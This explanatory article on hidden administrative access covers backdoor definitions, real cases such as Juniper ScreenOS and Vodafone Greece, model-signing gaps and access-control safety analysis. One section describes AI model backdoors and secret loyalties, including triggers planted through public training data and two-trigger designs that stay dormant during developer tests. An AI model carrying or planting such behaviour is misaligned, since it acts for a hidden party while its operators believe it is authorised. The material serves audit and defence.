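# Hidden administrative access and how operators check for a second controller

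## What is hidden administrative access, and who counts as a controller?

Hidden administrative access is the power to run or alter a computer, held by someone its known operators are unaware of. Administrative access includes the ability to change the machine's code, settings or permissions, and to start or stop it. Many machines have had hidden access of this kind. Thomas and Francillon's *Backdoors* (2018) analyses eleven cases from real products, including a D-Link router that let in any browser sending a particular identifying string, with no password.

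A company might keep an AI server in a locked room and have three named administrators look after it. The hardware vendor that built the server publishes updates for it, a model supplier provided the AI model it runs, and an automated deployment account (a program with its own credentials) installs new software without anyone typing a command. If asked who controls the server, the company would probably name only the three administrators. That answer leaves out at least the vendor, the supplier and the deployment account, even though nobody has hidden anything.

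### Principals and controllers

A controller is any person, organisation or program able to direct or alter the machine, whether or not it is doing so now. The server's access lists contain principals rather than controllers. A principal is an identity to which a system grants rights, such as a person, a service account or an AI agent. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called a principal "the unit of accountability" and used a separate term, "protection group", for a principal that several people share.

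A server's list of principals can differ from its list of controllers. If three administrators share one login, the server has one principal but three controllers. Someone who gets in through a programming error is a controller but may not be a principal.

Even an accurate list of principals needs interpreting. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) include machines, roles, services, groups and encryption keys among the principals. They connect principals through a relation called "speaks for", where A speaks for B if a request from A counts as a request from B. A person can reach a program only through keystrokes, wires and keys, so a chain of "speaks for" links has to run from the key that arrives over the network to the administrator, and from the administrator to the group with the right to change files. A second controller can join at any link.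 Under one axiom of the theory, any principal can allow any other to speak for it, so an administrator can pass on full powers without changing the list of administrators.

### What makes something a backdoor

A backdoor is a way around a machine's normal access checks, built in on purpose and hidden from the machine's users. Thomas and Francillon break it into four parts, all of which it needs to work. Their simplest example is a login program with a few added lines of code. The *input source* is where the signal comes from, in this case the login prompt. The *trigger* is a test of whether the username equals "backdoor". The *payload* is the code that runs if it does, which marks the user as an administrator and opens a command line. The *privileged state* is that open command line, with full rights.

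Their definition also requires the construct to be present, at least in part, in both the developer's plan of the system and the actual system, but absent from what the user expects. The same code would be an ordinary feature if the manual described it and the customer had read the manual.

Official definitions do not consistently require intent. The US standards agency NIST's glossary includes any undocumented way of gaining access under *backdoor*, while the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* includes a US commission's wording from 2020, "an intentionally designed vulnerability". The intent requirement is worth keeping because the term would otherwise cover every forgotten test account and many bugs, which call for different remedies.

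A backdoor can sit anywhere in the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a system's security to hold. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry also names firmware. Lampson, in *Computer Security in the Real World*, adds setup information, such as passwords and permission lists, and shows that the size of the base depends on what the owner wants to guarantee. If an office network's only rule is that its machines may use the internet only to browse the web, the trusted computing base is just the firewall. Adding a rule that no downloaded software may run brings in the browser and its settings. The AI server's trusted computing base includes nearly everything inside the case, because its rule is that nobody may change anything except the three administrators and the deployment account acting on their instructions.

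### The layers of the server, and who can change each

The chips are the lowest layer. Before delivery, their designers and manufacturers decide what the chips do. After that, only someone with physical access to the machine can replace one.

Firmware is software stored in a device's own chips, and it runs before or beneath the operating system. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists about two dozen firmware entries for an AI server, covering the start-up code, graphics processors, network adapters, storage drives and power supplies. Eight companies besides NVIDIA make parts on the list, including Intel, Broadcom, Samsung and Micron, though some of those parts are alternatives to one another.

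According to NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide*, an administrator downloads the update package from the vendor's support portal and installs it either from the operating system or through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer inside the server. The prerequisites include the BMC's network address, a user name and a password, and the guide's sample commands use "admin" as both the user name and the password. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) describes the BMC as working separately from the operating system and allowing remote control even when the system is off. Anyone with the BMC's password is therefore a controller of the server, even without an account on its operating system.

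The three administrators can change the operating system. Its publisher can also change it through updates, and so can the deployment account if somebody gave it the rights. The list is longer for the applications because it also includes the developers of every library they use.

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. The model supplier chose them, and anyone who can overwrite the file can replace them. An administrator who opens that file finds an enormous table of numbers, none of which reads as an instruction; Google (2025) called models "an uninspectable collection of weights". The model also runs with prompts and settings: the standing instructions sent with each request, the template that arranges the text, and the list of tools the model may use. Any account that can edit these files can change what the model does without changing the weights.

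### Hashes and signatures

Operators can check files in any of these layers using hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. If the hash of the weights on the server matches the one the supplier published, the two files are for practical purposes identical. A digital signature ties a file to a named publisher, who computes it from the file's hash with a secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that whoever held the private key signed exactly that file.

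*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for AI models that lists the hash of every file in a bundle and puts one signature over the whole list. The bundle can include the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model processes. NVIDIA uses this format to sign each version of the models it publishes.

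A valid signature shows only who held the key. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a cheat can sign a backdoored file just as validly as an honest publisher signs a clean one. Their main concern is the gap between the file the supplier signed and the file that runs. Many users run a quantised copy, in which somebody (usually a third party) has stored the model's numbers at lower precision to make it smaller. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most popular collections of such copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and none recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild the copy exactly and compare hashes. Much of the trouble is missing documentation. In a trial on four collections, they supplied two settings that the publishers had left out, and seven of eight files then came out identical to the last bit.

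Signatures are less likely to catch changes to prompts and templates than changes to weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights, and continuing to edit templates afterwards. Signing the entire bundle and verifying it whenever the model runs blocks the attack that the paper demonstrates.

Signatures also depend on mathematics that quantum computers may break. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged owners of national security systems to prioritize firmware signatures that can withstand quantum computers. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agency did so because such signatures, and the hardware that anchors them, may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase.

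### Six kinds of unexpected access

People often use "backdoor" for all of the following, which differ in whether anyone intended the access to exist and whether using it requires a login.

| Kind of access | Did anybody intend it? | Does it need a login? |
|---|---|---|
| Documented access that the operator has overlooked | Yes, and openly | Usually, and the login is valid |
| Undocumented vendor access | Yes, though perhaps for an innocent purpose | Sometimes; a fixed password or a special message may do |
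| Implanted backdoor | Yes, on the part of whoever planted it | Usually not; the trigger takes its place |
| Accidental flaw | No | Often not |
| Stolen credential | The theft, yes; the machine itself is as designed | Yes, somebody else's |
| Behaviour trained into a model | Yes, if someone chose training data to produce it | No |

Overlooked access is likely to be common. Lampson observes that people complain at once when too little access stops them working, but too much access goes unnoticed until an audit or an obvious attack. Lampson describes one large company that had left the administrator password blank on more than half of its installed database servers. On the example server, overlooked access might be a support login that the vendor's contract describes on page 40 but none of the three administrators remembers.

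Undocumented vendor access and an implanted backdoor can look the same in the code, because the difference is who put them there. Thomas and Francillon report that many manufacturers describe their undocumented access as left-over debugging functions, or as a way to update settings without asking the user. Other manufacturers unknowingly ship third-party software that contains a backdoor. A vendor may therefore truthfully deny having built a backdoor even though the machine has one.

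Accidental flaws are harder to distinguish from backdoors than the table suggests. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program copies input into a space too small for it, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory in a way that lets an attacker redirect the program. A developer can also leave such a flaw on purpose, which Thomas and Francillon call a deniable backdoor. They concede that nobody can tell it from a mistake on technical grounds alone. Old versions of the software may show who introduced the flaw and whether the change had a legitimate reason, but judging that takes human intuition. Intent matters a great deal for assigning blame, but it hardly affects who can control the server, because anyone who knows about the flaw can use it.

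When someone steals a credential, there may be nothing wrong with the machine itself. Lampson and colleagues say that an administrator's key "speaks for" that administrator, so every request a thief makes with the key counts as the administrator's own. They limited how long a system relies on the link between key and administrator before checking it again at the source. This shortens the time a thief can use the key but doesn't reveal the thief.

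The older vocabulary fits trained behaviour least well. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes models that misbehave when they encounter a trigger, such as a particular phrase, from models with a secret loyalty, a trained disposition to advance someone's interests without the operators' knowledge. A triggered model still has recognisable versions of the four parts in Thomas and Francillon's definition of a backdoor, with ordinary text as the input source. A secret loyalty needs no trigger, so it is not a backdoor by that definition, although whoever instilled it is certainly a controller. Neither kind requires an account on the server, and an attacker can plant a trigger without access to the developer's systems by placing text in public data that the developer later trains on. The model then acts with the rights the operators gave it, and the logs show an authorised program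 taking permitted actions.

### Control that nobody is using

Ability is what makes someone a controller, and the law has a precedent for this. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, part of the US rules on foreign investment, defines control of a company as the power to decide important matters "whether or not exercised". In one of its examples, an investor with nine per cent of the shares controls a company because it holds veto rights, including one over the dismissal of senior executives. The analogy is loose because a server's hidden controller, unlike a company's investor, has signed no agreement, but somebody who can only switch the server off, and never has, is likewise a controller.

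Active control tends to leave traces, such as a login, a changed file or odd network traffic. Thomas and Francillon write that in practice people find backdoors by taking a program apart or by noticing suspicious events when someone uses one. The second method cannot find a backdoor that nobody is using. Years of trouble-free service are also weak evidence that a system has no backdoor. Lampson points out that a system enters very few of its possible states in ordinary use, and whoever wrote the backdoor can pick a trigger from the others.

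A backdoor's author can also make accidental discovery less likely. Banerjee and Aarne describe a model backdoor that needs two triggers at once, such as signs of an American codebase and a particular company's name, so that it stays dormant in the developer's own tests. A trigger can also depend on the system clock, so it doesn't need a message from outside.

A dormant controller must leave the means of control in place, and how hard that is to find depends on the layer. An unused login belongs to an account that an administrator can look up in a list. An unused backdoor in a program or firmware exists only as code, which someone has to obtain and analyze. A backdoor in a model is a pattern spread through the weights, with no specific line of code to find.

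## Has hidden administrative access been found in real machines?

Yes, investigators have found it in a database, telephone switches, firewalls and a robot dog, and two of these cases went unnoticed for more than three years. The table also lists the Computrace laptop agent and Yutong's electric buses. Their makers openly keep remote access, but journalists and security researchers have often discussed both as possible backdoors.

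| Case | Who held the access | Where it sat | How long it lasted | What it allowed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borland InterBase | Borland's programmers, and anyone who learned the password | A login compiled into the database program | 1994 to January 2001 | Changing any database, and sometimes taking over the computer | A developer reading newly published source code |
| Vodafone Greece | Unidentified intruders | Software in four telephone switches | About August 2004 to March 2005 | Listening to the calls of about 100 people | Text messages that failed to arrive |
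| Juniper ScreenOS | Unidentified intruders | The software of a firewall | Decryption from September 2012, login from April 2014, both to December 2015 | Full control of the firewall, and reading encrypted traffic | Juniper's internal code review |
| Computrace | Absolute Software, and potentially anyone able to impersonate its servers | Laptop firmware | Since about 2005, by design | Installing software, even after the owner wipes the disk | Researchers in 2009, and crashes on a laptop before a 2014 study |
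| Unitree Go1 | Unitree, and anyone with the right key | A service on the robot's computer | Apparently from 2022 to at least March 2025 | Using the cameras and controlling the robot | Two researchers taking the firmware apart |
| Yutong bus | Yutong | A mobile link to the battery and power controls | From delivery, by design | Updates and diagnostics, and in theory stopping the bus | A test by the transport operator Ruter |

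### Access that the maker built in

InterBase, a database program from the American company Borland, had no access controls before 1994. In *Back Door Security Threat in Interbase Teaches Broader Lessons*, Schneier (2001) traces its hidden login to a design problem that arose when Borland's engineers added these controls. They stored the user names and passwords in a database inside InterBase, so the program had to open that database to check a password, but it also had to check a password before opening any database. The engineers solved this by adding a fixed login that worked on every copy, with the user name "politically" and the password "correct".

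CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, warned in *Interbase Server Contains Compiled-in Back Door Account* (2001) that anyone who could reach the server's network port could use InterBase's built-in login to change any database on the server. If InterBase was running with full system rights, an intruder could also overwrite any file on the computer. Customers could not change the password or delete the account.

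The login meets the definition of a backdoor, though none of this suggests that Borland wanted to spy on its customers. CERT/CC had received no reports of anyone exploiting it by January 2001, but that is weak evidence that nobody had used it in the previous seven years, because hardly any customer knew there was a login to look for. Schneier wrote that people were scanning the internet for vulnerable servers within days of the announcement.

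The Unitree case is harder to classify. Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found a preinstalled remote-access service called CloudSail in the firmware of the Go1, a robot dog that the Chinese company Unitree sells to consumers and research institutions. According to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*, the service becomes active once the robot detects an internet connection. The robot then opens an outbound tunnel through which someone elsewhere can send it commands. A firewall that blocks incoming connections will usually allow this tunnel because the robot starts it.

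According to the researchers' advisory, *CVE-2025-2894*, the tunnel gave complete remote control to Unitree and to anyone else with the correct key. One known key has since stopped working, but owners are still advised to remove the service. The official vulnerability record, GCVE's *Unitree Go1 Robot Dog Backdoor Control Channel* (2025), labels the affected software version with a string that begins with a date in May 2022, the best public clue to how long the tunnel had been there.

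According to the news site ZME Science, the researchers did not say whether Unitree installed the tunnel as a backdoor or through bad design. CloudSail is a commercial remote-support product, so its presence is at least as consistent with a forgotten support tool as with espionage. In either case, a stranger with the key could drive the robot.

### Access that intruders planted

In the Greek case, the intruders took over a wiretapping function already built into Vodafone Greece's telephone switches. The main technical account is IEEE Spectrum's *The Athens Affair* (2007), by the computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis. The switches, made by Ericsson, came with functions for copying calls when the police obtained an order. Vodafone had not bought the separate program that normally operates those functions and records each use. The intruders wrote software that operated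 them directly and sent a second copy of each call to prepaid mobile phones. Their targets included the prime minister, the defence and foreign ministers, senior military and police officials, activists and journalists.

The software had about 6,500 lines of code, according to The Register (2007). The intruders kept it out of the lists of active programs that administrators saw. They also altered the part of the switch that reads typed commands. If someone typed six spaces after an ordinary command, the switch stopped logging and suppressed the alarm that should have reported this, so an administrator reading the logs would have found nothing wrong.

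In January 2005 the intruders updated their software and apparently made a mistake, because some text messages stopped arriving. Vodafone referred the problem to Ericsson, whose engineers found the planted code. Vodafone then erased it instead of watching to see who used it, and also lost crucial log data and the visitors' books from one exchange. The company was later liable for a fine of €76 million. The Register reported in July 2007 that police had made no arrests and that suspicion had fallen on foreign intelligence agencies, especially the US National Security Agency (NSA). James Bamford reported in The Intercept in 2015 that Greek authorities had issued an arrest warrant for a former US embassy official, but the public record still does not establish who held the access.

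In December 2015, Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software of its NetScreen firewalls. CERT/CC lists two flaws. One was a password that let anyone who could reach the firewall's remote login take full control. The password looked like one of the program's many debugging messages, presumably so that a reviewer would overlook it.

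The other flaw let an eavesdropper decrypt traffic on a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link between two sites. Checkoway and colleagues analysed ScreenOS in 2016 and traced the flaw to the random number generator used to make the encryption keys. The generator, Dual EC, uses a published constant, and whoever chooses that constant can keep a secret value that lets them predict the generator's output. Somebody had replaced Juniper's constant with a different one. This changed only one number in a large program, and the firewall kept working normally.

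CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, dates the first software version with the decryption flaw to September 2012 and the first with the password to April 2014. The password remained in the software for about 20 months, yet a researcher at the security company Fox-IT reported finding it within six hours of the announcement. Outsiders had little to search once they knew that the password existed and which versions contained it. Rapid7's *CVE-2015-7755* (2015) counted about 26,000 of these firewalls with remote login open to the internet. Juniper said that nobody could tell whether anyone had used the decryption flaw, since an eavesdropper who copies traffic leaves no record on the firewall.

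### Access that the maker disclosed

Computrace is an anti-theft product from the Canadian company Absolute Software, which works with manufacturers to build part of it into laptop firmware. If a thief wipes the disk, the firmware reinstalls a small program the next time Windows starts. That program contacts Absolute's servers and downloads the rest. Absolute can then locate the laptop or delete its files. Absolute advertises this persistence, and companies pay for it.

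In 2009 Alfredo Ortega and Anibal Sacco of Core Security showed that an attacker could redirect the Computrace agent to a different server because it did too little to verify the server's identity. In 2014 researchers at the security company Kaspersky reported finding the agent active on laptops whose owners said they had never turned it on, or even heard of it. The researchers had begun investigating after system crashes on a colleague's personal laptop. They found no proof that anyone had used Computrace for attacks. In 2018 Arbor Networks found copies of the agent that somebody had altered to contact servers linked to a Russian hacking group.

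Disclosure has to reach the person operating the machine. An IT department that bought Computrace knows who the extra controller is, but someone who buys a second-hand laptop with Computrace on it may not, even though Absolute has hidden nothing.

The Yutong case caused more alarm, though there was less evidence that anything had been concealed. Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo region, tested a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL at an isolated mountain site. Ruter reported in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* that Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics. A Romanian SIM card connected the battery and power controls to the mobile network, so Yutong could in theory stop the bus. The VDL bus had no such link, so it could not receive software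 fixes wirelessly.

Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever stopped a bus. ScandAsia, a news site covering Nordic ties with Asia, describes the connection as legitimate maintenance access. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) reports that Ruter also found the connection easy to isolate and poorly concealed for a secret shut-off switch. This is some evidence against a hidden purpose, but little can be inferred from it about what Yutong could do with the connection if its interests or its government's demands changed.

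Yutong rejected the findings. In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says that it updates buses only with the operator's approval and that the updates do not affect vehicle control. A commentary from RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, adds Yutong's assurance that the update system has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking. These assurances may not fully address Ruter's concern, which was the power supply. A bus without power stops however well its steering is protected, though Yutong may have meant "propulsion" to include the power supply. Asking for approval is also only a procedure, and if the link can work without that approval, Yutong remains a controller. Fortune (2025) reported that Ruter responded by tightening its security requirements for new buses.

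### Supermicro: an accusation without a public exhibit

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had planted tiny chips on server circuit boards made for Supermicro, an American hardware company. Its article, "The Big Hack", relied on 17 unnamed sources and said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The chips supposedly worked through the server's remote-management computer (the BMC) and could make the server fetch more code from the attackers.

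Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in unusually specific terms. Apple said it had never found malicious chips in its servers. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. In December 2018 Supermicro announced that an outside investigations firm had tested a sample of its boards, including the model in the article, and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

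Such an implant is technically feasible, and some of Bloomberg's sources may have described a real investigation, but in eight years no one has publicly produced a board with the extra chip. Independent laboratories could settle whether the implant existed by examining one such board, whereas clean boards only make a widespread operation less likely. The story remains unconfirmed and is probably wrong in at least its broadest claims. China's 2025 accusation that Nvidia's chips might contain backdoors, which Nvidia denies, raises a similar problem of evidence.

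### The NIST curves: a suspicion that mostly dissolved

Suspicion about the NIST elliptic curves lasted much longer, and it ended differently because anyone could test an answer against public numbers. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the web, uses agreed curves with equations of the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, where the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime. For five widely known curves, the number b comes from the hash of another number, called a seed. NIST published the seeds in 2000. The NSA had supplied them without explanation, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

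The hash prevented the NSA from choosing b directly. But the agency could have tried seed after seed until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician credited with the seeds, remembered hashing a joke sentence about deserving a raise, but could not reproduce it. Solinas died in 2023, and that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for the original inputs. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, Valsorda doubted the backdoor theory, following an argument by Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes. The NSA could have found a weak curve by trying seeds only if a very large class of curves were weak, and outside mathematicians would probably have noticed such a class in 25 years.

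In October 2026 an internal Claude model at Anthropic found the answer in under half an hour, without being told about the joke sentence. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes the steps. The model guessed that the NSA had used an ordinary 1990s random number generator and compared 34 possible arrangements with the published seeds. In several seeds the top bits of each 32-bit block were always zero, a pattern typical of a generator in the C programming language's standard library. The model then used a mathematical technique called lattice reduction to work out the generator's internal state, and ran the generator backwards to its starting value, which was the time on the computer's clock. The recovered times all fell between May 1997 and April 1998.

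Anyone can run the same generator forwards and compare the results. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, did this with a new Go program. It starts the generator with a timestamp, takes 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed, and rejects any that does not give a valid curve. For the curve P-256, the timestamp was from 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd candidate. The Austrian site news.at, in *P-256 und die NSA*, notes that the method reproduces all 160 bits of each recovered seed. There are far too few combinations of date and position for such a match to be luck.

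The discovery matters for the backdoor theory because it limits how many seeds the NSA could have tried. Valsorda generously assumes the agency could pick any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 usable candidates after it. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so the agency would have had roughly a billion choices, or just under 30 bits (each bit doubles the number of choices). A technique that Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described for targeting a hypothetical class of weak curves assumed 70 bits, about a trillion times as many choices. Valsorda concludes that the finding completely rules out this technique.

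With a billion choices, the NSA could still have found a curve with a weakness that affects one curve in a billion. Koblitz and Menezes' argument is strongest in that case, because a weakness that common would be hard for everyone else to miss. Valsorda's program finds 21 valid seeds in the relevant runs, but the standards bodies published only 10 of them, and nobody knows why they skipped the rest. The factor of 16 in the estimate allows for this. Infobae adds that nobody knows the origin of one little-used curve's seed or of several curves' base points, the fixed points from which calculations start. None of these gaps suggests a backdoor, and the NSA's choice now looks like ordinary programming that its author misremembered.

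### Did audits or chance expose the hidden access?

Juniper's code review is the clearest example of a successful audit, though the company has not explained what prompted it and earlier reviews had evidently missed the code. Ruter's test was also deliberate, but it examined a link that Yutong had not hidden. The InterBase discovery depended on Borland publishing the source code and on one developer's curiosity. Makris and Finisterre also chose to examine the Go1, though they were not responsible for running it.

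The intruders in Greece were discovered because they broke something else. Side effects also exposed other attacks. An engineer found the 2024 backdoor in xz Utils, a widely used compression tool, while investigating half-second delays in logins, and Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, came to light after computers in Iran kept restarting. A more careful intruder would have caused no delays or crashes. Operators' routine security checks found none of the four cases of undocumented access in the table.

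### Why the list cannot show how many cases remain

The number of discovered cases depends on how many exist and how likely each is to be found. Six discoveries would be typical if there were ten hidden controllers and people found 60 per cent of them, or if there were 600 and people found one per cent. The list doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. It also omits cases that a vendor quietly removed in an update, and it doesn't count products that somebody searched thoroughly and found clean.

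Biologists' method for counting fish could estimate the total number of backdoors, including undiscovered ones, if two teams independently searched the same products. Suppose one team finds 10 backdoors and the other finds 12, with four in common. The second team has found 40 per cent of the first team's discoveries. If it was equally good at finding the rest, its 12 are about 40 per cent of the total, which would be about 30. The cases in the table cannot support this calculation, because different people found them by different means in different products. Even a well-run search would probably give too low a figure, since both teams would tend to miss the same well-hidden backdoors.

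The known cases are also probably the ones that were easier to find. A reviewer can recognise a fixed password in readable source code, but a deliberate flaw that looks like a mistake may be recorded as one. The durations in the table have the same bias. InterBase's hidden login lasted seven years before somebody found it, the longest in this group, but a login that nobody has found yet could be older.

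## Can operators list everyone and everything that can change the system?

Operators can list every account, key and program that their systems recognise, and they can usually work out which of these could gain administrative access. The list is often longer than they expect, because one of them can gain power through other accounts without being made an administrator. But it will not include anyone who gets in through an unknown flaw or with a stolen key.

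### The access matrix

The standard way to record who may do what is a table called the access matrix. Purdue University's *Formalizing Access Matrices* traces it to a 1971 paper by Lampson, which Graham and Denning refined a year later. Each row represents a principal, each column represents something principals can act on, and each cell lists the principal's rights over that thing.

Suppose the company with the AI server hires a contractor to speed up its software tests. The contractor can edit the build file, a list of commands that turns source code into a program ready to install. Part of the matrix looks like this:

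| | Build file | Deployment account | Server's system files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three administrators | read, edit | change its settings | change |
| Deployment account | run | | change |
| Contractor | edit | | |

The last column gives the contractor no rights over the system files, but the contractor can still change them because the deployment account runs whatever the build file contains. A principal's effective permissions are everything it can do, including through chains of other accounts and programs, so they can exceed the rights listed in a cell.

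### The safety problem

Permissions also change, so a matrix that is harmless today may become harmful later. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models these changes as a fixed set of commands. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it performs a few basic operations, which can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a principal or an object. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

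The safety problem is to determine whether any sequence of commands, starting from the current matrix, could put a given right in a cell that lacks it. For example, an operator might need to know whether the contractor could ever obtain the right to change the system files. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can solve the safety problem for every possible set of commands.

Their proof shows that a permission system can imitate any computer. It begins with a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, according to a table of rules. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever stop (the halting problem). Harrison and colleagues turned the machine into an access matrix:

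- Each tape cell that the machine has visited becomes a principal. Each principal "owns" the next, which keeps the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the principal has over itself.
- The machine's current state becomes one more right, which only the principal for the machine's current cell has.
- Each rule becomes a command. Take the rule "in state q, on reading X, write Y, move left and switch to state p". Its command checks that a principal has q and X, deletes both, adds Y in their place, and gives p to the principal on the left.
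- When the machine moves onto a new stretch of tape, the command creates a new principal.

At most one command can run at any moment, so the matrix goes through the same steps as the machine. The right that represents the machine's final state appears only if the machine stops. An algorithm for the safety problem would therefore also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

The result rules out a universal method, but someone may still settle the question for one particular system, as Harrison and colleagues took care to point out. Restricting the commands sometimes helps. UC Davis' *April 7, 2017 Outline* (2017) and Purdue University's *Safety Analysis in HRU* list the main cases:

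| Restriction on the commands | Does a general algorithm exist? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| They never delete or destroy anything | No |
| They never delete or destroy anything, and test at most two rights each | No |
| They never delete or destroy anything, and test at most one right each | Yes |
| They test at most one right each and never destroy a principal or object | Yes |
| They never create anything | Yes, but it may be extremely slow |
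| They perform only one basic operation each | Yes, but it may be slow if the commands can vary |

Few real systems fit the rows marked "yes". Creating a file normally takes two operations, making the file and recording its owner, so the last row excludes almost every real system. Harrison and colleagues called such systems "not terribly realistic". A real computer can hold only so many accounts and files, so the question is answerable in principle. But when no new accounts or files can be created, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve it.

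In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li (2006) reported two errors in the 1976 paper. One was in the proof for commands that perform a single operation, where Harrison and colleagues assumed that they could ignore deletions. By their own definition, a right leaks whenever it enters a cell that lacked it just before. When a principal loses a right and regains it, the right has therefore leaked, and this could not happen without the deletion. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof, and its conclusion still holds.

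The other error was in a claimed translation between the question of whether a right can leak anywhere and the question of whether it can leak to one particular object. Tripunitara and Li found five flaws in the translation. For instance, it fails if somebody destroys the object and creates it again. They supplied a translation in the opposite direction, the one that shows the second question is undecidable too.

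They also proposed a definition that suits operators better, under which the right must appear in a cell that lacked it at the start. An administrator who loses a right on Monday and regains it on Tuesday therefore does not count as a new controller. The problem is still undecidable under this definition, even for one named principal and one named object.

A different weakness in the 1976 definition, its treatment of administrators, probably matters more to an auditor. Administrators can grant rights whenever they like, so a test that includes them will nearly always find the system unsafe. Harrison and colleagues suggested removing trusted principals from the matrix before the test, but according to the Purdue University lecture, this also removes any attack that passes through them. On the AI server, an auditor who trusted the deployment account and removed it would miss the contractor's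 route.

### The take-grant model

The safety problem becomes easy if the rules for passing on rights are simple enough. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes take-grant as a response to the 1976 result. It represents a system as a diagram of points joined by arrows. The points are principals and objects, and a label on each arrow gives the rights that one has over the other. Two of the rights are special, "take" and "grant", and only four rules can change the diagram:

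- If A has the take right over B, A can acquire any right that B has.
- If A has the grant right over B, A can give B any right that A has.
- A can create a new principal or object and have any rights over it.
- A can give up rights of its own.

An algorithm can decide in linear time whether A could ever obtain a given right, so doubling the size of the diagram roughly doubles the work. This is true even though the rules let principals create new points forever, because rights can flow both ways along an arrow. If A can take from B, then B can also obtain A's rights, provided that both cooperate. B creates a new object and keeps take and grant rights over it. A takes the grant right over the object from B and uses it to give the object one of A's own rights, which B then takes. A group of principals connected by take or grant arrows therefore forms an "island", where anyone can share any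 right with anyone else. Certain paths through files and other passive objects act as bridges between islands. The algorithm only has to look for a connected route, not try out sequences of commands.

Principals may not all cooperate, so Snyder also defined theft, in which a principal obtains a right without any of its original holders granting it. Those holders may still help in other ways, since a thief could trick them. Snyder then worked out the smallest number of principals who must act for a right to reach a given place, which is four in an example from UC Davis' *Lecture 2, April 1* (2026). This number is useful to operators because a route that needs one dishonest person is more worrying than one that needs four.

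The take-grant model's four rules cannot describe everything in a modern company. For example, they cannot express that a right expires on Friday or that two people must agree. The doctoral thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* concluded that people can use the model to find security flaws in existing systems if they extend it first. An auditor can use the same basic approach without the full theory by drawing the routes by which one principal can act through another, then searching for paths.

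### The contractor's route to the server

The contractor's route has three links:

**contractor** → can edit → **build file** → supplies commands to → **deployment account** → can change → **server**

Every night the deployment account runs the build file with the account's rights. If the contractor adds a line that changes the server's settings, the deployment account will run it. In take-grant terms, anyone who can edit what an account runs has the take right over that account. The contractor can therefore take the right to change the server in one step, without anyone else's help, which counts as theft in Snyder's sense.

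The contractor's name need never appear in the server's records. Harrison and colleagues described something close to this, an "indirect" right that lets one principal read a file through another. Their command adds the read right and immediately deletes it, so the matrix looks the same before and after. Similarly, an auditor who compared the server's permissions on Monday and Tuesday might see no difference, even though the contractor had used administrative access in between.

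Removing any one of the three links breaks this chain. The simplest change is to take away the contractor's right to edit the build file. The company could also keep the contractor's edits in a separate copy that the deployment account does not run until an administrator approves it. Or it could take away the deployment account's right to change the server and have an administrator install each new version by hand, but this is safe only if the administrator checks what the build produced.

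Separating the build from the installation would be a less effective fix. The company could run the build file under a new account with no rights on the server, and let the deployment account install only the finished program. This would stop the contractor from issuing commands as the deployment account, but the contractor could still use the build file to add code to the program. That code would later run on the server with whatever rights the program has there.

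Removing a link also helps only if the contractor has no other path to the system. The contractor might belong to a group that can edit a template used by the build file, or might be able to ask the help desk to restore the old rights. Somebody has to search the whole diagram again after each change.

### How an audit works

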